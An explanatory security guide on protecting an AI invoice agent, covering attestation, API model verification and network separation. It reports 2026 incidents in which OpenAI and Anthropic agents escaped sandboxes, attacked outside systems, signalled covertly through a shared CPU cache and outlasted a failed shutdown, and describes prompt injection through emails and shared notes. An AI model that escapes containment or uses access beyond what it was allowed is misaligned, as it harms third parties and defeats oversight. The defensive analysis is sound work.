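On servers, a common form is the confidential virtual machine. Cloud providers run many customers' virtual machines on one computer under a control program, the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. With AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and keeps a table of each page's owner, so the hypervisor cannot read a page or swap it for another undetected. A separate security processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the attestation report. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

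This protection does not extend to graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, so a hypervisor could still read the weights and prompts in a GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode to prevent this. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's own attestation report. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on session keys and encrypt everything that passes between them, and the GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way.

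The wholesaler's harness needs no GPU, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Whether the harness needs a TEE depends on where it runs. In a rented cloud, a TEE is meant to stop the provider's staff and software from tampering with it. If the harness runs on the wholesaler's own machine in a locked server room, a TPM may provide most of what is needed.

An operator can also use attestation to protect secrets. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an encrypted model and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. The wholesaler could protect the payment queue's credential the same way, so that a thief who copied the server's disk could not use the credential stored on it.

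### Layered attestation in Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) extends attestation to the whole agent with a system called Omega, which protects agents in a rented cloud whose provider may be malicious or compromised. Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simple, but each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server supports only about 500 at once.

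Omega instead puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and uses processor-enforced privilege levels to separate them from the management software. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The platform software and an orchestrator run below it. The orchestrator manages the agents and checks their tool calls. The agents and the model run at the lowest level and can't write to the memory of the software that measures them.

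| What Omega measures | What takes the measurement | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | AMD's security hardware | Before the virtual machine starts |
| Firmware and platform software | The boot chain, using a software TPM inside the monitor | During start-up, which halts on a mismatch |
| GPU | The GPU's own attestation, which the platform software checks | During start-up |
| Agent code, model and the agent developer's policy | Omega's attestation service | At first use, with the result kept for later |
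| Input, the user's policy and the result | Omega's attestation service | At every run |

A user first sends Omega a nonce, and Omega returns a hardware-signed report containing the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. After checking the signed report, the user sets up a shared key with Omega that encrypts all later requests. Each request includes another nonce, and Omega returns the answer with a report on the input, policies, code and model that produced it. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because each run adds only the new measurements to the stored ones.

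Measured attestation times were 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent and about 0.2 seconds for the input and output. A first request would take almost 26 extra seconds. If the first three attestations were stored and reused, attesting the inputs and outputs for 200 invoices a day would add about 40 seconds in total, a delay suppliers would not notice.

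Running the agents inside the protected environment also slows them down. On web tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each turn took on average 7 per cent longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than with containers, excluding the time for measuring. Omega was 5 to 20 per cent faster per turn than a setup with one confidential virtual machine per agent. The GPU's confidential mode reduced the model's throughput by less than 3 per cent at one request per second.

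Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype without two important parts of the design, the privilege levels and the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time, which is plausible because an agent switches only a few times per turn. The security consequences are harder to estimate. Reusing a stored measurement is safe only if nobody can change the component or the stored value in the meantime, and the missing isolation is supposed to help ensure this.

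They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs or attacks, assuming an attacker could read, change and drop any network message. The proof shows that if a user accepts a final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the requested configuration. The proof assumes the hardware's reports are correct and covers only the protocol, not the prototype's code.

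On Omega, the wholesaler could show which harness, model and policy produced a payment request, but not that the model is harmless. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as the remedy for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model. Attestation works if an attacker swaps in a different model after approval, but if the approved weights already contain the backdoor, their hash will still match the approved one. The invoice agent's model also runs behind an API, so Omega couldn't measure it unless the developer attested its own servers.

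### Attacks with access to the memory hardware

The threat models of Omega and the processors it uses exclude physical attacks. In autumn 2025, two research teams showed how much this exclusion matters.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a roughly $50 device that sits between the processor and a memory module. In their attack, Battering RAM, the device behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects memory accesses. It let them read protected memory in Intel's older SGX environment and get a tampered virtual machine past attestation on AMD SEV-SNP.

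In October, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that records traffic to newer DDR5 memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. The team exploited this repetition to recover keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. They also used the attack to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

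Both attacks require someone to open the server, install hardware and control the host software. They break the guarantee that a valid report comes from genuine hardware that is protecting the software it describes. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of these protections, and AMD said it did not plan to mitigate them.

That reply is less reassuring in a rented data centre than in the wholesaler's server room, because a cloud customer uses a TEE to avoid trusting the provider, whose staff can open the server. Anyone holding a stolen signing key can also sign false reports from any machine, and a verifier that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip would accept these too.

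Birkholz and colleagues had already noted that people can attack a device they physically possess. They suggest that a verifier accept only particular devices, such as those on the operator's own premises. The wholesaler could list the identities of its own servers in the verifier, which would then reject a key from a machine elsewhere. An intruder in the wholesaler's server room might still succeed. Neither attack helps a fraudster who can only send emails.

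### Checks without attestation hardware

Some systems check the agent itself without measuring the machine it runs on. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt hash with approved versions before the model runs. Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulated federation of organisations, mostly with 75 trials per attack across five models.

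One attack silently replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The substitute did the job, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap. Identity and certificate checks stopped none of these attempts, while the comparison with the approved model stopped all of them. The comparison also stopped every replaced tool and every edited system prompt, up from 81 and 27 per cent respectively.

These perfect scores show that a mismatch leads to a refusal if the report about the agent is true. The simulation gives little reason to believe such a report, because a single process describes its own model and tools and then checks that description. Nguyen and Husain do not measure program files, containers or host machines. They identify a tool by its module and function names, so an edit inside the approved function would presumably pass. Comparing the model and tools takes 0.2 microseconds, far too little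 time to hash a model's weights.

Nguyen and Husain have also released software that lets one organisation check another's agent. Before answering a supplier's agent, the wholesaler could use the software to find out what that agent claims to be running. But the supplier's own host would produce the report, and Nguyen and Husain concede that the software can't detect false reports from a compromised host. Their measurements come from the simulation, not from this software.

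*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent can currently do. Each agent has an identifier on a blockchain and signed credentials that describe its model and tools. Before two agents work together, one sends the other a small task with a deadline. For example, the task might be to summarise a new text, fetch the date with one tool and hash the text with another. A correct answer by the deadline is good evidence that the agent is online, can follow instructions and can use its tools.

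Completing the task is poor evidence of whose instructions the agent is following, because a hijacked invoice agent could still summarise a text and compute a hash. It also doesn't show which model did the work. An issuer checks that separately by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's output, but only when it grants the credential, so the agent could switch to another model the next day.

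The two agents can also compare hashes of their shared conversation to check whether either has lost part of it. Xu and colleagues claim that a dishonest agent couldn't fake this check without forging a signature or finding two texts with the same hash. Their proof doesn't support that claim, because their threat model lets an attacker control the agent, which has its own signing key. The agent could keep a clean copy of the conversation, sign the hash of that copy and act on a different text, so the check can detect only accidental loss.

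The experiments measured speed and cost but did not test any attacks. The full exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once. That delay might be acceptable at the start of a long collaboration, but not before every tool call.

### What "expected and unmodified code" covers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code". Suppose the wholesaler follows this advice by running the harness in a confidential virtual machine and attesting it at start-up.

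| What goes wrong | Does the start-up check catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone edits the harness before it starts | Yes, because its measurement changes |
| Someone edits the system prompt before the harness starts | Only if the measurements include the prompt |
| The harness loads a malicious plug-in an hour later | No; a later check can, if the machine measures plug-ins as they load |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the harness and changes its code in memory | No, because the measured file was the approved one |
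| The approved release contains a planted function | No, because the approved value includes it |
| The model developer replaces the model behind the API | No, because the weights are on another company's machines |
| A supplier's email contains instructions for the agent | No, because no measured component changes |

The recommendation is worth following for the first three cases, where checking the right components at the right time can detect the alteration. The planted function shows that "expected" means only that someone approved the code. Birkholz and colleagues express the same reservation by describing attested systems as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

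In several of the other cases, something changes after a check but before the action that relies on it, which is known as a gap between time of check and time of use. The Australian guidance warns that if an organisation checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated decision to allow access. The guidance also recommends fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

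Suppose the wholesaler attests the harness at 11:30, the fraudulent email arrives at 11:38 and the agent requests the payment at 11:40. Another attestation at 11:39 could reveal a plug-in that the harness had loaded since the first check, but not the hijack, because the email changed only the agent's context.

Adding a hash of the context to each report wouldn't help either, since the wholesaler has no approved contexts to compare it with. Omega's measurements of inputs are therefore useful mainly to investigators.

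The simulation by Nguyen and Husain shows the same division. Their check stopped every edit to the system prompt, but when they hid instructions in data that the agent read, 52 per cent of attacks were stopped with or without the check. That share depended on the models used. Two never resisted, while another resisted in 93 per cent of trials.

Attestation is therefore most valuable for software that doesn't take instructions from the text it processes. Omega, for example, has a separate engine in its platform software that checks tool calls against fixed rules. When Bodea and colleagues planted instructions in the model's context, the model attempted malicious tool calls about 98 per cent of the time, even though its weights and code were unaltered. The engine blocked these calls or held them for a user's confirmation, but the researchers had written each set of rules with the attack in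 mind. An email containing planted instructions can change what the agent requests but not the engine's rules, and attestation can confirm that the approved engine and rules are in place.

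## Checking which model answers behind an API

Attesting the wholesaler's own servers does not verify which model answers behind the API, and the model name in each reply is only text that the developer's server fills in.

Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models with questions such as "Who are you?" At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer. Answers about size or compression were correct less than 5 per cent of the time, and a system prompt with a false identity usually changed the answer.

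### Why the served model may differ

An API provider may be the model's developer, a cloud company or a reseller. Providers often quantise models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. They may also route requests to a different version under heavy load.

Other differences come from updates and mistakes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The company listed the change in its public changelog, but a customer who missed the entry could have kept using the old name. The paper also mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

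Some resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints (each one model offered by one seller) from three resellers that don't disclose where they send requests. A classifier trained to recognise models by their answers matched 11 of the 24 to a model other than the advertised one. Its identification of the substitutes is less certain. It matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to a 9-billion-parameter model, yet on a hard mathematics test these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. A model that small could hardly do so well, so the sellers may have used a model that the classifier wasn't trained to recognise.

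The wholesaler buys directly from the model developer, so it should worry less about fraud than about a quiet update or a routing error.

### Comparing outputs with those of a reference model

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the API and a trusted reference copy produce the same distribution of answers to a chosen set of prompts. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

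MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference answers, q and q′ are two answers from the API, E is the average over such pairs, and k counts the positions where both answers have the same token. Suppose the reference model answers "paid in full" and "paid in cash", while the API answers "paid by card" twice. The reference answers agree in two positions, the API answers agree in three, and each pair of one reference answer and one API answer agrees in one, so the estimate is 2 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 3. If the API were running the reference model, the estimate would be close to zero on average.

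A real test uses hundreds of answers. The auditor shuffles them between the two groups many times, recomputes the statistic each time, and rejects the null hypothesis if fewer than, say, 5 per cent of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the original.

Gao and colleagues compared an API's answers with those of a reference copy of the model, using 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt from each. In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as differing from the reference. Each audit cost less than $1.

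Cai and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this test by mixing models. When a compressed model supplied only 20 per cent of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. For smaller models, it detected compression less than 20 per cent of the time even without mixing. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

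A newer test uses much shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick one item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models have different favourites, so the counts differ between models. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per question from a trusted endpoint and 50 from the suspect one. With invented numbers, the result for one question might look like this:

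| | Red | Blue | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted endpoint, 1,000 answers | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Suspect endpoint, 50 answers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected from the suspect endpoint if both run the same model | 34.3 | 10.5 | 5.2 |

The chi-squared statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over both endpoints and all colours. Here it is 19.9. Two identical models would produce a value at least this large about once in 20,000 tests, a probability called the p-value.

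Miao and colleagues combine the p-values from five questions by averaging tan(π(½ − p)), which is very large when p is tiny and zero when p = ½. One revealing question is therefore enough to make the combined p-value small. They raise any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001. If one question gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the average is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005.

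With 250 requests per audit, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for a reusable set of reference answers. In simulations, they could also estimate the share of answers from a substitute model, typically to within about 6 percentage points, but only if the reseller mixed models at random.

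These results look far better than the earlier ones, but the task was easier in that every substitute was a different model, not a compressed copy of the advertised one. For some models, the test also often rejected an endpoint running the right model after minor changes to settings. These changes included neutral system prompts and shorter output limits. A reseller could still recognize the test's unusual questions and answer them with the real model, a problem that Miao and colleagues leave for future work.

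All these tests need reference answers from a source the auditor trusts. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the usual source is the developer's own API. The wholesaler could use that API to check a reseller, but has no independent source for checking the developer.

### Rounding differences between machines

An auditor who has the weights may still need statistical tests, because rerunning a request at temperature zero may not reproduce the API's text exactly. Cai and colleagues made this comparison with 100 prompts and two open models, and the commercial APIs' output never exactly matched their own.

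The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling.

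The effect is usually too small to change the chosen token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, however, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different outputs. A verifier therefore has to tolerate small deviations, and a provider can hide equally small changes within that tolerance.

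### Fingerprints of the internal computation

A provider that cooperates can return evidence of the model's computation along with the text. While producing each token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which depend closely on its weights. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider condense some of the largest activations into a fingerprint of 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the finished text and checks whether the resulting activations are close enough to those in the fingerprint.

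Running a model over a finished text to check it takes less time than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, used TOPLOC to check their work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The verifier can also check only a random sample of answers, since the provider doesn't know in advance which ones the verifier will pick.

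*SVIP* (2024) lets the verifier check the model without running the full model each time. The provider returns activations, and the verifier feeds them to a small program trained to do well only on activations from the right model. Training that program still requires the right model's weights.

The TOPLOC paper reports that its method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for small changes and argue that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantisation. Their fingerprint uses random combinations of the activations. In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, it distinguished 4-bit quantised versions from the originals almost perfectly after two tokens.

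Karvonen and colleagues point out a weakness common to activation fingerprints. A provider could run the right model over text from any source and return a valid fingerprint. This wouldn't save the provider money, because it would still have to run the expensive model. But an intruder on the provider's servers could change the account number in one payment request and then compute a valid fingerprint for the altered text.

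Karvonen and colleagues' second method also checks the choice of tokens. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own choice.

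The provider doesn't have to compute anything extra, but it has to use the agreed seed. This method needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit compression reliably. Because of rounding, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model when the provider and verifier used different graphics processors.

Developers of closed models don't release their weights, so the wholesaler couldn't run any of these checks itself. It would need an outside auditor with access granted by the developer.

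### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof could let a customer check which model answered without having its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that it computed the answer from the committed weights and the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without rerunning the model, and the chance of a false proof passing is negligible.

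Computing the proofs still takes far too long, despite remarkable progress between 2022 and 2024. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the 2024 system zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and a model makes one pass for every token it writes. At that rate, proving a 100-token payment request would take more than 22 hours, while the supplier waits for payment.

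A dishonest provider could still commit to the wrong weights from the start. The proof would then show that the provider used the same model throughout, but a trusted party would have to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

### What the wholesaler can do

The wholesaler can check whether the model has changed even without the weights or the developer's cooperation. It should first pin the version by requesting a dated release such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` instead of a general name that the developer may later point to a newer model. If the developer is honest, pinning keeps planned updates from changing the model unexpectedly, but the wholesaler can't see whether the server runs the requested version.

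To detect unannounced changes, the wholesaler can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues do this with prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score. At temperature T, a token whose score is higher by d is exp(d/T) times as likely to be chosen as the other. For a difference of 0.01, the ratio is 1.01 at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.001. At temperatures close to zero, a tiny change to the weights can therefore turn an even split between two answers into the same answer every time.

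The wholesaler would send the API short random prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that each produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found such a prompt with fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the APIs they tested. The wholesaler would record 50 answers to each of the five prompts, then send each prompt three more times at every check. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In tests on altered open models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90 per cent of the time.

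At that accuracy, a single check can easily be wrong. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. At 200 invoices a day, the wholesaler's agent would process 800 during a four-day wait. More frequent checks should shorten that wait.

The method also needs a suitable prompt, and a separate search found none for about a fifth of 131 endpoints. It fails too if the API hides the model's first tokens, as some do with reasoning text. If the API reports token probabilities, the wholesaler could use a more sensitive method from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). That method detects a single step of further training from one output token per request.

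An alarm doesn't show what caused it, and most changes may be harmless. To find out whether a change matters, the wholesaler needs a regression test that reruns a fixed set of old invoices with known correct outcomes, both on a schedule and after every alarm. If the new version mishandled 2 per cent of invoices, a set of 200 would show at least one error about 98 per cent of the time, but it could miss much rarer errors.

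The set should include difficult cases, such as partial deliveries, credit notes and emails with planted instructions. When Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with its apparent substitute, the two scored within 2 percentage points on a science test but 11 points apart on harder mathematics. Old invoices also resemble the agent's normal traffic, so a provider would find them harder to single out than a famous benchmark.

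A regression test can also catch failures that an identity check would miss. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

If every check passes, the wholesaler has good evidence that the API still behaves as it did when it was approved, but no proof of which model was approved. If the developer's servers ran the wrong model from the first day, the reference answers came from that model too, and later answers will match them. These checks also wouldn't catch a single altered answer to a real invoice, so the payment queue has to check each request, whatever model produced it.

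## Separating agents, tools and internal systems

The model will sometimes return a harmful request, however carefully the wholesaler checks its agent. The damage depends on the agent's reach, meaning all the systems and actions it can affect, directly or indirectly. Separation reduces reach by removing connections, which limits the damage even if nobody notices that the agent is acting harmfully.

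The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a customer support agent. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in domains of their own.

### Five layers, from the inside out

The innermost layer isolates a single program. The invoice agent has to open PDF attachments, and a malicious PDF can exploit a flaw in the PDF reader to run an attacker's code. A container limits the reader to its own files and processes, but it shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, so the code could escape through a kernel flaw. A microVM, which is a small virtual machine, has its own kernel. The wholesaler could start one for each attachment, give it the file but no network connection, retrieve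 the extracted text and delete the machine. Malware in the PDF could then reach only that invoice.

Virtual machines have flaws too, and they share hardware. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, OpenAI asked a group of agents to break out of microVMs in a test, and they succeeded. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* describes another test, in which agents on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets without a network connection by using the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the machines shared. OpenAI added checks for this to its monitoring. Separate physical machines would remove the shared cache, but the wholesaler has little need for them to read PDFs. Its bigger problem is that the extracted text still goes to the model, along with any instructions an attacker planted in it.

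Each agent also needs its own storage and memory. Suppose the invoice agent shared a notes folder with an agent that answers customers' questions. A stranger could persuade the second agent to note that a supplier had changed banks, and the invoice agent would later read this as its own memory. Separate folders prevent that. The wholesaler could also keep separate notes for each supplier, so that one supplier's email can't influence how the agent handles another's invoices. The invoice and customer agents can usually still pass text to each other through a business system that both can write to, for example by adding comments to an order.

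The wholesaler can put the agent's machine in a network zone with a firewall that refuses every connection not on a short list. Gary Barlet of Illumio said at a December 2026 event that agencies should enforce access limits this way instead of relying on instructions to the agent, MeriTalk reports. Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a test from Anthropic's zero trust guide to argue that rate limits and extra hops only delay an automated attacker, which can keep trying with little effort, whereas a missing connection leaves it nothing to try. Both men work for companies that sell segmentation, but their argument also applies to an ordinary firewall, whose rules don't change with the model's input.

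Abrams also recommends tying each rule to the identity of a process instead of a network address. The wholesaler could use the harness's SPIFFE name, so that another program on the same machine doesn't get the same access. The firewall can't control where a permitted tool connects next.

Traffic to the outside world should leave through a single proxy that passes requests only to listed destinations. For the invoice agent, the list needs one entry, the model developer's API. Name lookups need the same restriction. Before a program connects to a website, it sends the site's name to a resolver, which returns a network address. An ordinary resolver forwards names it has no record of to servers on the internet, so the name leaves the network even if the firewall would block the connection. The wholesaler should give the zone a resolver that answers only for listed names and forwards no others.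 Data can still leave through any listed destination that accepts it.

Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that code running in ChatGPT's container couldn't make general internet requests but could install software packages through internal proxies. A separate function with more privileges could download files from some public addresses.

The outermost layer protects the logs. In another of the Australian guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs. At the wholesaler, the firewall, the proxy and the tools would send their records to a server on which the agent has no account. The harness can also keep its own log, but investigators should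 trust it no more than the agent's own statements. Even protected logs contain text that outsiders wrote, so if the wholesaler later has another AI agent summarise them, an instruction planted in an email can reach that agent too.

### Reach as a graph

An agent's reach can be calculated from a diagram of the systems and the connections between them. An arrow runs from system A to system B if A may connect to B, or if A holds a credential that works on B by any available route, such as a remote administration service. The agent's reach is every system found by following arrows from the agent, and then from each system found, until no new ones appear.

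Suppose the wholesaler has 40 systems, including the agent's server, on a flat network where any system can connect to any other. That makes 40 × 39 = 1,560 arrows, and the agent can reach all 39 other systems in one step.

In the next case, the agent is in a zone with four listed tool endpoints. The mail tool reads a mailbox that holds copies of invoice emails. The order tool reads the order database and the supplier register. The payment tool writes to the payment queue, and the archive tool files each finished invoice in the document archive. None of these five systems may open connections to other systems, so the agent can reach four tools in the first step and the five systems behind them in the second, nine in total.

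Then someone installs the archive tool on the backup server to avoid needing a separate machine. The backup server logs in to all the other systems every night with an administrator account, which the archive tool can now use too.

| | Flat network | Zone with four tools | Same zone, archive tool on the backup server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New systems in step 1 | 39 | 4 | 4 |
| New systems in step 2 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
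| Total reach | 39 | 9 | 39 |

The agent's permissions and the firewall rules around it are the same in the last two columns, so someone reviewing only the agent would miss the change. To get back to nine, the wholesaler has to move the tool to its own server and give it an account that can only add files to the archive.

The graph overstates an attacker's reach because it counts every arrow as a way to take over the next system. If the archive tool accepts only requests to store a file, an attacker also needs a flaw in the tool to take it over. Suppose each system has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw the attacker can exploit. The chance of at least one such flaw is about 32 per cent among 39 systems and 4 per cent among four. The zone therefore reduces the number of systems an attacker can try and limits where a successful attack can lead.

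Credentials that the agent finds while working can also add arrows to the graph. If a colleague once emailed a password to the invoice address, the agent can reach whatever that password opens from inside the zone. The wholesaler should therefore search the agent's mailbox and files for credentials before drawing the graph.

Data can also leave through a chain of permitted connections. Abrams warns that an attacker could trick an agent into reading customer records with one permitted tool and emailing them out with another. This is a good reason to let the invoice agent's mail tool read messages but not send them.

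The number of systems doesn't measure their value. The nine systems include the payment queue because the agent can't do its job without it, so the wholesaler still needs to check each tool call.

### Boundaries that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes and could install software from an internal package store. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the store was connected so that it could download packages. Agents exploited flaws in the store to get online and then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They also left each other messages in the store, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

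In this environment, OpenAI had removed the agents' direct connection to the internet. The agents were still connected to it indirectly through the store, which OpenAI relied on to carry only packages.

Fixing individual flaws left that path in place. OpenAI says in its technical report that staff took the store offline on 5 July after an outage, blocked the vulnerable functions they knew about and removed a credential that many agents shared. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again through a different flaw.

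OpenAI then changed the design to bar high-risk workloads from any direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies stored web content when a task needs it. Untrusted code must run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI planned the new design around the possibility that an attacker or agent could take over any single workload, service or machine.

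The wholesaler's count of 40 systems leaves out support services such as the authorisation server, the log server and the exit proxy. They belong in the graph because the agent connects to them and they have connections or powers that it lacks. Someone who took over the proxy could reach the internet, and someone with control of the authorisation server could issue tokens for every system that accepts them.

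OpenAI's first upgrades didn't prevent another escape on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. TecnoAndroid attributes this to a misconfigured name resolver. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. The agent ran for about two and a half hours (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). OpenAI paused training until 1 October. Later in October, it announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access, using an offline collection of web pages.

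Anthropic's incidents were simpler. Its models were also taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards, in environments built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and the models attacked real organisations' systems. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes this as a mismatch between the boundaries in the instructions and those the technology enforced.

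Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to run such tests without internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the API keys stay outside the sandbox, and partners must verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk test sandboxes to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts.

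An open connection can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first reported three incidents, the earliest from April. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress criticised the company in a letter because the April incident had gone undetected for about three months. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had found only in August. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. METR, an independent research organisation, is investigating the incidents. Its November report on Anthropic was instead about the company's use of AI in its own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

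Sometimes nobody had set a clear boundary. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents were deliberately given internet access, but OpenAI notes that they had no explicit instructions on how they could use it. One of OpenAI's models took two unsanctioned actions. The public record may also be incomplete, since according to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until after Reuters reported it.

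Most of these agents were trying to solve hacking exercises, so they were far more likely than an invoice agent to look for a way out. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the models with the harness and system prompt of its coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the exercise to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. This is more reassuring about an agent left to itself than about one that an attacker has redirected. The incidents also involved faults that any operator could have, such as a shared service with too many connections or an unchecked setting.

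The wholesaler can test its settings with a short script, run inside the zone before each start and after every network change. The script could try to contact the systems the agent shouldn't reach directly, open an outside website and look up an unlisted name. If any attempt succeeds, the harness shouldn't start.

### The connection to the model developer

Even a perfectly configured zone has to let the invoice agent's text out, because the model runs elsewhere. The model developer receives the full context of every call, and an intruder on the developer's servers could read it too.

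Even if the firewall allows traffic only to the API, code that took over the harness could send data to an attacker's account by calling the API with the attacker's key. The exit proxy should therefore hold the wholesaler's key, add it to each request and remove any other key. The wholesaler should also switch off API functions it doesn't need, such as web search on the developer's servers, because they can send data from those servers to other destinations.

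Hosting a model internally removes this exit. The wholesaler would have to choose a model with downloadable weights, which may handle difficult invoices less well than the one it rents, and pay for graphics processors and people to maintain them. In return, it could hash the weights and decide when to change versions. The model server would need its own zone without internet access, or it could become another shared route out.

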